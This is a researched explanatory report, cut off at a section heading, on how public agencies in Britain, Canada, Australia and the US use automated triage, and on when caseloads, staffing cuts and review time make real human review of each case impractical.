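# Cost, Caseload and Automated Triage in Public Agencies: When Human Review Stops Being Practical

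## What is automated triage, and what would a meaningful human review involve?

Automated triage is the use of software to sort cases by complexity, risk or value, which determines which cases staff review, how closely, and in what order. Welfare offices, immigration departments and tax authorities use it when they receive more cases than their staff can examine closely. Most promise that a person still makes every decision, or at least every adverse decision (one that harms the individual concerned, such as a refusal, a suspended payment or a debt). How well this promise protects people depends on what the reviewer is able to do with the case.

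### One visa application, from arrival to decision

A tourist who wanted a British visitor visa in 2023 applied to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which had processed over 1.29 million such applications in the first nine months of 2022. In *An inspection of visit visa operations*, Neal (2023), the government's independent immigration inspector, followed the process through the decision centres at Croydon and Liverpool. The Home Office's staff guidance, *Complexity application routing solution (visits)* (2023), explains the logic of the software that routes applications.

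An uploader, normally a clerk at the junior Administrative Officer grade, handles the file first. The uploader loads it into the case system, confirms the biographical details, links the supporting documents and checks for earlier applications. The uploader then runs the routing tool, a Microsoft Access database that pulls some answers from the case system, and types in the others, including income, place of residence and employment status.

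The tool sorts the application in up to three steps:

- It compares the form with risk profiles (combinations of attributes that officials have linked to immigration harm, some of which include nationality) and with tables of phone numbers and email addresses from earlier fraudulent applications. A match makes the case "complex", usually with extra checks, and ends the sorting.
- Failing that, it searches for a single strong indicator. A record of compliant past travel makes the case "non-complex"; a yes to any question about criminality makes it complex.
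- Everyone left needs at least three of nine weaker positive attributes, at least one of them verifiable against objective evidence or official records. Applicants who fall short go into the complex group by default. Nobody has found anything wrong with them; the tool simply had too little to call them easy.

Another team carries out any extra checks, such as verifying documents or interviewing the applicant. An allocator then gives non-complex files to Administrative Officers, who may grant visas but not refuse them. Complex files go to the more senior Executive Officers, who may do either. An Administrative Officer who has doubts must pass the file to a more senior officer. Managers or peers are supposed to review a tenth of decisions afterwards.

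A person does decide, but before that person opens the file, software has determined the official's grade and training, whether extra checks come first and, in practice, how long the applicant waits. Among applications that arrived on 1 November 2022, about 92 per cent of non-complex ones got an answer within 15 working days, compared with 50 per cent of complex ones. Both groups paid the same standard fee.

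### Four functions

The British tool mainly routes cases, matching them to staff. It does this fairly well. Neal's inspectors checked 100 applications and found one that the tool had misrouted, plus three that staff should have escalated later. It is harder to establish whether routing stays separate from the decision. In 81 per cent of the sample, the inspectors saw no sign that it had influenced the outcome. In the rest, officers had written in their notes that they took the routing into account, which staff described as a standard line they were expected to include.

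Software can also approve the easy cases. *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, a page from Canada's federal immigration department (IRCC), describes a tool that approves the eligibility of routine visitor applications. An officer still checks admissibility, makes the final decision and may overturn the tool's finding. The tool cannot refuse anyone, but applicants outside the routine group do not get the faster processing.

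A flag is a signal that a case may be wrong or risky, such as a match with a known fraudulent phone number. Flags can help staff catch forgeries. In one week at Croydon, staff found 80 to 100 in applications that the tool had sent for extra checks. But a person flagged by mistake faces more questions and a longer wait.

Even ranking a queue, which sounds like the mildest form of triage, can decide cases. The ICO, Britain's information regulator, describes in a decision notice a Home Office product called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which applies business rules so that enforcement staff do not have to search for the next case to consider. Nobody receives a refusal from such a list, but if staff never reach the cases at the bottom, the ranking has decided the outcome of those cases.

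Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, give a formula for the chance that a ranked person is served. Suppose an agency can serve B people, and A people rank above a group of n. Each member's chance of service is 1 if A + n is no more than B, and 0 if A is B or more. If the cutoff falls inside the group, the chance is (B − A)/n. For example, if a team can examine 100 files, and 60 are ranked high, 80 medium and 200 low, then all the high-ranked files will be examined, each medium one has a 40 in 80 chance, and the low ones have none. If 20 more high-ranked files arrive, each medium file's chance drops from a half to a quarter, although nothing about the 80 people in that group has changed.

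No scheme can cover 340 files with 100 examinations, but scarcity does not determine who goes without. Moon and Guha compare strict ranking with a weighted scheme that reserves a share of the budget for every group, so that no group's chance falls to zero. Choosing strict ranking over the weighted scheme is a choice about who gets nothing. Going unreached amounts to a refusal for someone waiting for housing, but to acceptance for a taxpayer whose suspicious return sits low on an audit list.

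### What kinds of software do this

Fixed rules are "if this, then that" instructions that officials write and can read. The three-attribute threshold for British visas is an example. Such rules are easy to explain but, like any threshold, crude.

Data matching compares one set of records with another to find where they agree or conflict. Matches can be false, so the Home Office requires a caseworker to confirm the full phone number before any extra checks begin. The British tool compares only the last nine digits because applicants write dialling codes in different ways.

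A statistical risk score is a number or category that software derives from patterns in past cases. IRCC, for instance, uses machine learning on old files to estimate how likely an officer is to approve a similar one. This predicts what officers do, which may differ from what the law requires, and habitual errors in the old decisions can carry over into the sorting of new cases.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn from large bodies of text and can read, summarise or draft free-form documents. They are the newest of these tools, and some agencies use them only for supporting tasks in casework. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, a parliamentary briefing note, describes assistants that answer enquiries and help with administrative tasks, and rules out any AI tool that makes or recommends a refusal.

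A ban on machine learning would not solve most of the problems of triage, because several of the best-known triage systems don't use it. In *Visas*, a written parliamentary answer, the British minister Malhotra (2024) stated that neither the current visa routing tool nor the "streaming tool" that the Home Office abandoned in 2020 used AI. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists nine Canadian tools that approve all or part of an application, and five of them run only on rules that officers wrote.

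### Four conditions for a meaningful review

A review is meaningful when the reviewer has the time, information, competence and authority to reach a different result. If any of these is missing, the review is only nominal. Legal tests of human involvement overlap with this list but do not match it. Neal found that the British visa centres were, on the whole, good workplaces that made sound decisions, but they also provide examples of how three of these conditions fail.

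Time first ran short at the uploading stage, where staff had a target of 50 applications a day in Liverpool and 70 in Croydon. Nobody gave the inspectors a reason for the difference. One uploader told them, "We are not reading the information – we are just looking for trigger words". Uploaders don't decide applications, but what they type determines the routing, and decision-makers complained of a growing number of uploading errors.

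A reviewer can have plenty of time and still lack information. In Liverpool, a team leader emailed uploaders telling them not to enter extra income from family, friends or investments into the tool, even when applicants had declared it. Anyone who relied on the routing result was relying on a partial account of the applicant's finances. In a more serious case, applicants of one nationality who matched a risk profile should have had extra checks before a decision. Their files went straight to decision-makers instead because, a manager explained, the profile "was making a lot of work". The checks then took place only if the officer meant to grant the visa, so an applicant with genuine documents could be refused without the one step that might have proved them genuine.

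Competence suffered when the centres recruited quickly to clear their queues. They were short of trained senior officers and of the line managers who would normally check new colleagues' work. A manager or peer had carried out a second review on 16 of the 100 applications in the inspectors' file sample, and the inspectors had concerns about the quality of two of those reviews. Two is a very small number, and haste could explain the problems as well as inexperience, but these cases show that adding a second reviewer does not guarantee a competent review.

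Australia offers the clearest example of reviewers lacking authority. Assessors interview older people and record the findings in the Integrated Assessment Tool, whose algorithm produces a classification that determines the level of home care each person can get. Assessors used to be able to override the result. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate inquiry that the government decided, in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget, to remove that power, and the change took effect in November 2025. Formally, a human delegate still makes the classification decision, but in emails that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released, officials explained that delegates must follow the method the rules prescribe.

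*Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports the minister's defence that the algorithm relies on assessors' input and does not replace it. That fairly describes the information flow, but supplying the inputs does not let assessors reject the output. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded in October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

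A reviewer can also have authority but be discouraged from using it. Junior visa officers in Britain must pass doubtful files to a senior colleague. But they had a target of 40 to 50 applications a day, and Neal found that files they passed up did not count towards it.

### Reading the numbers

Agencies usually describe triage with a few rates that are easy to misread. In a hypothetical case, software screens 100 benefit claims and flags 20 as probably wrong.

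| | Claim is wrong | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The 12 correct claims in the top row are false positives. If staff examine all 20 flagged claims, they will find real errors in 8 of them, a hit rate of 40 per cent. The hit rate does not count the four wrong claims that the software missed, because nobody examined them.

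Suppose reviewers clear 9 of the 20 flagged claims. The override rate, the share of the software's recommendations that reviewers change, is then 45 per cent. An agency that also counts the 80 unflagged claims as recommendations would report 9 per cent for the same work. Perfect reviewers would have cleared 12 claims, so even if all nine overrides were right, three people with correct claims would still face an adverse decision. Some of the nine could also be among the eight claims that really were wrong. An override rate near zero is suspicious when the hit rate is 40 per cent, but a higher rate is weak evidence of good review unless someone also checks which cases the reviewers changed.

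Override rates also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the software. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) used past records from homelessness services in St. Louis to reconstruct a default rule for assigning households, then measured how often caseworkers departed from it. Departures towards a type of housing rose when recent exits had freed places there and fell when it was congested. Departures also peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year, although staffing and intake schedules might explain those peaks. Caseworkers may disagree with a recommendation just as strongly when no places are free, but they have less reason to override it.

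### Rationing before computers

Public agencies rationed services before they automated triage. In *Rationing Services*, a chapter of *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Lipsky argued that demand for free public services has no natural limit, so agencies must ration them, whether or not they admit it. He described a New York welfare office that shut its doors at noon because it already had as many Medicaid applicants as its staff could process that day. Quieter methods included long waits, extra paperwork, confusing procedures and waiting lists that nobody checked to see whether the people on them still needed help. His central observation was that officials could respond flexibly to any single client, but if they did so for too many, they would lose the capacity to do it for anyone. Managers who had to choose between quantity and quality would feel great pressure to choose quantity.

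Lipsky's account also contains an argument for triage. A first-come, first-served queue favours people who can more easily wait, and at first it has no way to identify someone with extraordinary needs, even though it seems fair. Triage can correct this, provided it measures need.

Jerry Mashaw, a Yale law professor, examined rationing on a much larger scale in *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), a study of disability benefits in the United States. According to the Federal Judicial Center, claims had averaged about 1,250,000 a year since 1974. Mashaw argued that at such volumes fairness has to come mainly from central rules and consistent management, because few cases reach a hearing or a court. He called this "bureaucratic rationality" and considered it a promising form of justice.

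Greenberg (1984), a judge who heard such appeals, called the book dangerous in a scathing review, *Mashaw, Bureaucratic Justice*, and defended the individual hearing. His own figures make that defence harder. Thirty-five referees had once handled the programme's 6,000 appeals, but by the early 1980s more than 800 judges could not keep up with 320,000 requests. Claimants put off by the time and effort of an appeal accepted their refusals, so only persistent claimants got the fullest human review. The judges had undoubted authority to reach a different result, and their individual reversal rates ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. Unless their caseloads differed enormously, a claimant's chances depended heavily on which judge heard the case.

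## Why do agencies adopt automated triage?

The New York welfare office in Lipsky's account shut at noon because its staff had no hours to spare. An agency in the same position today may well buy software instead. Money explains much of this, for two reasons that are easy to confuse. Some agencies expect the software to bring in more than it costs. Others have lost the staff who used to do the work and can't get permission to replace them.

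### How a spend-to-save case works

A spend-to-save case is a funding bid that justifies staff or software by the public money it should recover or protect. Suppose a benefits agency asks for $2 million a year: $1.2 million for software that flags suspicious claims, and $800,000 for staff to examine 10,000 of the flags. (The figures are invented.) The bid then runs through a chain of estimates:

- With a hit rate of 40 per cent, staff will find 4,000 overpayments.
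- At an average of $2,500 each, these come to $10 million.
- If the agency manages to collect 60 per cent of that, it recovers $6 million, or $3 for every $1 it spends.

A careful bid would also subtract what the existing checks would have found. Each figure in the estimate is a guess, and an agency that wants the money has a reason to be optimistic about all of them. If the hit rate, the average amount and the collection rate are each a fifth lower than forecast, the return drops by almost half, to about $1.54.

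The other 6,000 people in the example had correct claims, but they still have to find old payslips, write letters and wait. If that takes five hours each, together they lose 30,000 hours, none of which appear in the agency's budget. Some will miss a deadline or give up, and the agency will stop paying them. In the accounts, a stopped payment looks the same whether or not the person was eligible. If 300 eligible people lose $3,000 each, public spending falls by $900,000, which makes the bid look better.

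Suppose the same software could instead find 4,000 people whom the agency underpays by $2,500 each. Correcting this would be worth $10 million to claimants, but a spend-to-save case would count it as a $10 million cost. Spending twice as long on each flag might spare many people a wrong decision, but it would double the staff bill and reduce the return from $3 to about $2.14, unless the extra care also found more money. This can happen without anyone being callous, because a finance ministry can spend a recovered payment, but avoiding a wrong debt letter gives it no money to spend.

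Tax authorities make similar calculations, as Britain's HMRC did when it forecast the return on its travel-data checks. The logic applies to people as well as software, because a good auditor can bring in far more than their salary. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, collected $3.5 billion less in the 2025 fiscal year, as the agency shed thousands of auditors and other staff. One year's figure is weak evidence of how much revenue the departures lost, since large audits can run for years and a few big cases can move the total. Still, the IRS lost about a third of its auditors, whom a government strictly following spend-to-save logic would have let go last.

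The IRS also did not consistently record what its AI was supposed to achieve. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, found that more than a quarter of the entries in the agency's list of AI uses gave no information on the expected benefit. No one was responsible for managing AI investments across the agency, and the IRS had no process for checking that they served its goals. The IRS estimated that the two units most involved with AI had spent over $58 million on it in the 2024 fiscal year. The missing information makes it hard to check whether the AI produced the expected savings, though staff may have considered the benefits without recording them.

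### Fewer staff, more software

The National Taxpayer Advocate, the IRS's independent watchdog, reported that the agency's workforce fell from 102,113 to 75,702 in the year to June 2025 (Hussein, 2025, *Watchdog warns Trump's budget bill could complicate 2026 tax filing season*). Most of those who left took a resignation offer. TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax, counted 31,273 departures and about 2,000 hires between January 2025 and January 2026, a net fall of 28 per cent (*Snapshot Report*, 2026). The IRS hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, but its headcount barely changed (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*).

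The fall in staffing looks smaller over a longer period. The cuts took staffing back to roughly its October 2021 level, according to Journal of Accountancy's *New law, IRS workforce cuts raise red flags for tax season*. Heckman (2026), in *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities*, reports that in November 2026 the inspector general called the headcount "consistent with historical staffing" but noted that many experienced employees had left quickly. Review capacity has probably fallen by more than the headcount, because new recruits take longer over each case and can handle fewer kinds of case.

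Meanwhile, the number of AI uses on the agency's list rose from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, according to GAO. The timing doesn't suggest that software was replacing the people who left, because most of the growth came before the cuts, when the IRS had extra money. Congress had voted it about $79.4 billion in 2022, though later laws reduced the amount it could spend to about $25.9 billion. Part of the rise also comes from late listing, since 43 of the uses began before August 2022 but were added only later. Most of the 126 have little to do with triage, such as chatbots, transcription and tools that translate old computer code. Only 43 dealt with tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation.

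The cuts removed many of the people who ran the AI. The research unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI full- or part-time, and the team that governs AI across the agency lost more than three-quarters of its staff. A technology team lost half its people and paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 AI projects. The agency could not easily hire replacements because it was under a hiring freeze and a government-wide rule allowed one new employee for every four who left. Four-fifths of the AI uses involved contractors, but buying more software was also hard because the procurement office had lost over 40 per cent of its staff and the Treasury had begun to require Secretary-level approval for every new contract.

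Triage software can't simply replace reviewers, as one of GAO's examples shows. The IRS had a model for ranking tax returns for audit, but an official said the agency might never deploy it because the programme might no longer have the staff to carry out the audits. Officials also worried about the longer term. Such models are trained on the results of past audits, so fewer audits mean less training data, and a model that has fallen behind the tax law will select the wrong returns for the remaining auditors.

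Automation helped with routine work. Hussein (2026) reported in *IRS did better than expected in tax season after slashing staff* that the 2026 filing season went better than the National Taxpayer Advocate had feared, and that she gave technology some of the credit. Most people got their refunds without much delay. But those who needed to speak to a person often couldn't. The IRS answered 34 per cent of calls to its compliance lines and 19 per cent of calls to its line for victims of identity theft. Paper returns awaiting processing rose from 52,293 in December 2024 to 294,052 a year later, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

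To fill gaps left by staff cuts, the IRS moved 1,173 employees into taxpayer services against their will, over half of them from senior or specialist grades, according to TIGTA. New recruits, who would normally have learned to answer individual tax questions, instead learned the triage work of routing calls and answering basic questions about refunds.

Staff numbers at Canada's immigration department, IRCC, also fell, from 13,910 in 2023 to 11,148 in 2025, while it had a backlog of more than a million applications that had waited longer than its service standard. *Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's 2026–27 Departmental Plan* (2026) sets a 15 per cent savings target. The planned cuts grow from about C$155 million in 2026–27 to C$285 million in 2028–29 and remove about 318 full-time posts.

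Technology appears only in the last of five savings measures, alongside cutting consultants and reducing management. The others include charging people part of the cost of prescriptions and dental care under a federal health programme and limiting economic immigrants' eligibility for settlement services. Canada is also cutting its target for admitting new temporary workers and students from 673,650 in 2025 to 385,000 in 2026. The lower target doesn't limit how many people apply, and officers still have to spend time on every refusal.

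Rudolf Rojas of the US Department of Agriculture made the staffing argument bluntly in October 2026. At a conference in Washington, he called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" and added that "we just don't have the resources anymore", as Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*. His department oversees food aid, but Rojas manages IT and security and was talking about AI agents on the department's networks, not benefit decisions. He wanted the agents to have minimal privileges and to run unattended only behind strong risk controls and continuous monitoring. That may be reasonable for network tools, but monitoring that can catch an agent opening the wrong file is much less likely to reveal that a family didn't receive food aid it was due. An adviser at the US border agency wanted to keep humans in the loop when speaking at the same event.

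### Where the extra cases come from

The calculation depends on the number of cases as well as the number of staff, and the simplest way for cases to increase is for more people to become eligible. In August 2022 the United States passed the PACT Act, which extended benefits to veterans who had been near burn pits and other toxic hazards. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) later processed a record 3 million compensation and pension claims in the 2025 fiscal year, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*.

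New rules can also multiply an agency's work without adding claimants. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the American tax and spending law of July 2025, adds checks to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Most states have extended Medicaid to more working-age adults under the 2010 health reform. The new law requires most of this added group to show 80 hours a month of work, study, training or community service, or to qualify for an exemption. States must begin by 1 January 2027, though those making a good-faith effort may get extensions. From the end of 2026, states must also renew this group's eligibility every six months instead of every twelve.

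A state with 500,000 such enrollees will go from 500,000 renewals a year to a million. At each renewal, the state will also have to determine whether the person completed enough hours and, if not, whether an illness, a young child or something else excuses them. The law directs states to check the data they already hold before asking the enrollee. Payroll records will be enough for an employee with steady hours, but not for someone who cleans houses for cash or who has a bad back and no diagnosis. The obvious design is for software to clear the people with tidy records and for officials to handle everyone else. The law doesn't call this automated triage, but it is hard to see how a large state could cope without it.

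The same law gives states a financial reason to worry about errors in food aid. The federal government has traditionally paid the whole cost of the benefits. From October 2027, a state whose payment error rate is 6 per cent or more must pay part of that cost: 5 per cent if the error rate is below 8, 10 per cent if it is at least 8 but below 10, and 15 per cent if it is 10 or higher. Some of the states with the highest rates will have to start paying later. Since October 2026, states have also had to cover 75 per cent of the programme's administrative costs, up from 50.

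For a state that distributes $2 billion a year in food aid, an error rate of 10.1 per cent would cost $100 million more than a rate of 9.9 per cent. Near such a threshold, almost any software that cut the rate by a few tenths of a point would pay for itself. This is a better incentive than the usual spend-to-save case in one respect, because the error rate counts underpayments as well as overpayments. But the rate covers only households that receive food aid, so wrongly turning away an eligible family doesn't raise it. An agency that became stricter with doubtful applicants could therefore improve its score while making more mistakes overall.

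Data matching creates demand for automated triage because it adds cases that nobody filed. Suppose an agency compares a million benefit records with tax records overnight and finds that 2 per cent disagree, which gives it 20,000 new cases. Some are overpayments, some are clerical errors, and some reflect income that varied legally. An official would need weeks or months to find that many discrepancies by hand, so agencies never before needed the capacity to review them this quickly. When reviewers can't keep up, an agency may send out demands with little checking, as Australia did under Robodebt, or leave many of the matches unexamined while debts grow, as Britain did with Carer's Allowance. Agencies then buy more software to rank the matches.

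### Submissions written with AI

Lipsky described extra paperwork as one of the quiet ways to ration services, but chatbots have made paperwork easy to complete. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for cases where this has strained a service. They define "agentic flooding" as an AI-caused surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains the service, and they count ordinary chatbots as agents.

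A language model scanned 13 areas of government in each of 12 countries and proposed 2,288 services where AI might have caused a surge in demand. After a person removed 78 of them, the model gathered evidence on the rest in repeated rounds, with a second model critiquing the results. The first author then reviewed every case the models flagged for inclusion or removal. To be included, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make the service easier to use, evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and a public statement from an official or a reputable outside source attributing the change to AI. Eighty-four cases in 11 jurisdictions met these criteria.

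In 87 per cent of the cases, people used AI to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Submissions had become more complex in 90 per cent of the cases and more numerous in 60 per cent, with half showing both. Complexity matters as much as volume for review capacity, because a case that takes twice as long uses as many hours as two ordinary ones. Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, had both problems. Caseloads at some of these courts rose by 55 per cent in 2025, and the courts attributed most of the increase to AI-generated claims. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that the claimants were more likely to win.

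Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't establish that AI caused any of these surges or show how common they are. Their method collects only positive cases. Just 25 of the 84 cases include figures for volume over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Only nine cases concern benefits and social protection.

They support the AI explanation by pointing out that officials themselves blamed AI in 58 cases, and that any rival explanation would have to account for so many separate bodies in different countries making the same mistake. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because overstretched offices everywhere read the same news about chatbots, and AI is a more comfortable explanation for a queue than bad management. The German figure comes from only some courts, and a court can rarely be certain how a claimant drafted a letter. But the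 method probably also misses many real cases, since officials will notice a rambling 4,000-page submission more easily than a short form that a chatbot completed well.

In 21 of the 84 cases, governments introduced AI tools explicitly in response to the surge in requests, which officials believed AI was causing. Brazil, for example, wanted to catch AI-generated medical certificates in claims for disability benefit. That belief explains why these officials acted, whether or not it was correct. Most of the tools handled a single step of the process. In 14 cases, governments instead made it harder to submit a request.

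Some of the new demand is welcome. People who were entitled to a benefit but were put off by the form may now claim it, and an agency that budgeted on the assumption that many would give up will have to find the money and staff. Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest near-term risk in services where people can gain a lot of money and complexity used to deter them, such as courts and tax administration.

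### Speed, consistency and fraud

Apart from saving money, agencies automate to give applicants faster decisions. Waiting harms applicants, especially those who need a decision to pay their rent. IRCC approves most electronic travel authorisations, the light check for visitors who don't need a visa, within minutes, and having an officer read each one would bring little benefit.

Agencies also have good reason to want consistency, since reversal rates among the American disability judges ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. When VA began to automate some claims from the families of dead veterans in May 2020, its stated aims were speed, accuracy and consistency. The system reads documents such as death certificates and applies fixed rules. If a claim satisfies every rule, the system grants the benefit, authorises the payment and writes to the family, with no human involvement. It cannot refuse claims,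 and sends any it can't grant to staff.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined a sample from an estimated 8,100 such decisions made between September 2023 and August 2024. In most of them, the evidence supported paying the family. But at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had at least one legal or procedural defect, and at least 2 per cent contained legal errors that led to at least $2.7 million in improper payments. Many of the defects were minor, such as a wrongly formatted summary sheet. But some decisions left out findings in the claimant's favour that the law requires VA to record, which could matter later because those findings normally bind future decision-makers.

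The system was consistent, but a program with a faulty rule gets every case of that kind wrong until someone repairs it, whereas a clerk who misunderstands a rule gets only some cases wrong and a colleague may notice. VA had made faulty rules harder to spot by checking automated decisions against a less rigorous list than it used for human ones. Twenty further decisions from autumn 2025 showed similar errors. Even so, a grieving spouse might reasonably prefer a correct payment with a badly written letter to several months of waiting. The inspector general's findings are a reason to fix the rules and check the output properly, but a much weaker reason to send all 8,100 claims back to the queue.

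Catching fraud is a more political motive. A minister can announce a crackdown on fraud far more easily than a modest improvement in the accuracy of letters, and a tool meant to catch fraud can attract support even if its savings are small or impossible to measure. For example, IRCC's plan includes AI to detect altered documents, which recovers no money but fits the government's promise to "restore control" of immigration.

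Politicians cause problems when they use the word "fraud" loosely. The food-aid error rate, for example, includes honest mistakes by claimants and state staff. If officials treat every error as fraud, they will want software that finds suspicious people, even though a clearer form might prevent more errors.

### The dispute at Veterans Affairs

All of these motives apply to disability claims at VA, which paid over $195 billion in compensation to more than 6.9 million veterans in the 2025 fiscal year. The law also pushed the department towards automation. GAO told Congress in July 2026 that the PACT Act required a plan to modernise VA's benefits technology and called for automated decision support. According to VA OIG, the act also specified that automation "should not be end-to-end".

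The main tool, Automated Decision Support, collects records, checks facts such as a veteran's dates of service or whether a sailor came close enough to certain coasts to qualify, and shows the claims processor which requirements the claim has met. Paul Shute, who used to run benefits automation at VA, told The War Horse that about 86 per cent of the time a claim was pending was spent gathering the evidence, making sense of it and giving the veteran a decision. Choosing the outcome was one of the quickest parts. If so, software can save much of the time while leaving the final judgement to the claims processor.

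Officials can point to faster processing and fewer overdue claims. Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026) reports testimony by Margarita Devlin, a senior benefits official, that the average claim took 81 days in spring 2026, down from 141 in January 2025. Overdue claims had fallen below 100,000 for the first time since 2020. She put accuracy at over 94 per cent, the highest in two years, and said that the AI "does not make any decisions and will not deny a claim". VA was requesting $130 million for more automation and AI in claims processing.

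Tim Kennedy, a Democratic congressman, replied that the department's accuracy was 83.31 per cent if one counted whole claims. Both figures can be true, because a claim usually covers several issues, such as a knee injury and hearing loss, and VA had switched to scoring each issue separately. If a claim has three issues and each has a 94 per cent chance of being decided correctly, independently of the others, the chance that all three are correct is 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94, or about 83 per cent.

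VA's defence of the new measure is partly reasonable, because counting a whole claim as wrong for one small mistake tells managers little about what to fix. But veterans receive decisions on whole claims, and about one in six contained an error. VA completed 1,418,000 disability claims in the fiscal year up to 22 March 2026, according to GovCIO Media. At that error rate, about 237,000 of them contained errors, though not every error changes what a veteran receives.

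The people who use the software are less happy with it. In its *Statement for the Record* (2026), AFGE, the union that represents VA staff, told Congress that many private medical records wait 15 to 30 days for automated screening before a claims processor can see them. According to the union, the software then misstates which conditions the veteran is claiming for, adds information about conditions the veteran never mentioned, or marks a claim as ready for a decision when it isn't. Staff have to find and correct these errors, and the union argued that they would have been quicker reading the records themselves.

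The union has an interest in showing that machines can't do its members' jobs, and it gave no figures for how often these errors occur. But others have made similar complaints. FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that Nikki Budzinski, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees VA's technology, said in July 2026 that some examiners felt like an "unpaid software tester". In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*, VA employees told Hogan (2026) that a tool meant to speed up claims makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits.

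Some of the evidence against the department may have little to do with software. Katz (2026), in *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes*, describes an army veteran whose refusal letter discussed medical problems he didn't have and cited a doctor's opinion that the doctor had never given. The veteran suspected that someone had pasted in text from another person's letter, which a hurried employee could have done without AI. Katz also reports that the number of pending requests for a second review has doubled since January 2025. More errors could explain the rise, but so could a record number of decisions or a shortage of people to do the second reviews.

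The officials' evidence has a similar weakness. VA had 2,700 fewer claims examiners in July 2026 than in January 2025, by Budzinski's count, yet it was deciding claims faster. Either good software or staff cutting corners would explain that. Neither side has offered a fair test, which would compare error rates for similar claims with and without the tool, using the same measure of accuracy throughout.

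Robert Orifici, a senior technology official at VA, told the July hearing that a trained employee decides every disability claim. The department did automate grants to bereaved families, but those are a different benefit. For disability claims, the practical question is how much of the file the employee sees. Devlin praised the tools for sparing employees from having "to look through thousands of pages of medical records", according to MeriTalk. Her colleague Sandra Flint said that a decision-maker who thinks something is missing can look for it.

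That safeguard depends on the employee suspecting a gap and having time to search. VA's claims processors work to production quotas. They are supposed to get a lower quota when the computer system fails, but according to the AFGE statement, managers grant this unevenly, so staff can be marked down for time they spent locked out. A processor who distrusts the summary on the screen and opens the full medical record has to make up those minutes on the next claim.

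## At what volume does reviewing every case become impossible?

A reviewer who spends longer on one file has less time for the next, because a working year contains a limited number of hours. The average time available for each case is:

minutes per case = officers × productive hours per officer × 60 ÷ cases

Suppose an agency has 100 officers, each with 1,200 hours a year for casework. (The figures in this and the later worked examples are invented.) Together they have 7.2 million minutes, which allows 30 minutes per case if the agency receives 240,000 cases a year, but only 6 if it receives 1.2 million. If a proper reading takes 20 minutes, the officers can review 360,000 cases a year, or 30 per cent of the 1.2 million. Reviewing all 1.2 million would take about 333 officers.

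### Where the minutes come from

Courts that have measured how much time a full-time judge has for cases get a figure similar to 1,200 hours a year. Indiana Courts' *Weighted Caseload Measures and the Quarterly Case Status Report (QCSR)* (2024) starts with 365 eight-hour days and subtracts weekends, holidays, leave and training, which leaves 213 days. Administration, travel, general research and other duties take another 115 minutes a day. That leaves a judge 77,745 minutes a year for cases, or about 1,296 hours.

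Indiana also assigns each type of case a number of minutes, based on a study in which 472 of the state's 475 judicial officers tracked their time. A murder case counts as 1,038 minutes, a misdemeanour as 39 and an eviction as 12. In the state's worked example, a court's cases add up to 97,367 minutes, so it needs 1.25 judges and is a quarter over capacity if it has only one.

These are the times judges spend on cases, which may differ from the times the cases need. Twelve minutes may or may not be enough to decide whether a family loses its home. If overworked staff rush, the next time study will record the rushed times as normal, and the agency will appear to have enough people.

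Whether full review looks possible depends largely on how many minutes each case is assumed to take. Suppose 900,000 of the 1.2 million cases can be read properly in 4 minutes, and only the other 300,000 need 20. The agency then needs 133 officers instead of 333. This is the best argument for routing cases by complexity, provided the cases the software classifies as simple really are simple. Targets can also show how much time an agency expects a case to take. The junior British visa officers who had to process 40 to 50 applications a day would have had about 10 to 12 minutes for each, even if they worked eight hours without a break.

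In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on overloaded reviewers, Naito (2026) writes the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of cases, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. Past that point, some cases go unreviewed or reviewers examine each one less thoroughly. The invented agency could read 360,000 cases properly and leave 840,000 unread. Under the strict ranking that Moon and Guha describe, cases far enough down the list would have no chance of review. The agency could instead give each case 6 minutes, although hurried reviewers tend to make more mistakes. An agency that has promised human review may prefer the second option, because it can still say that a person looked at every case.

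### How long extra staff can keep up

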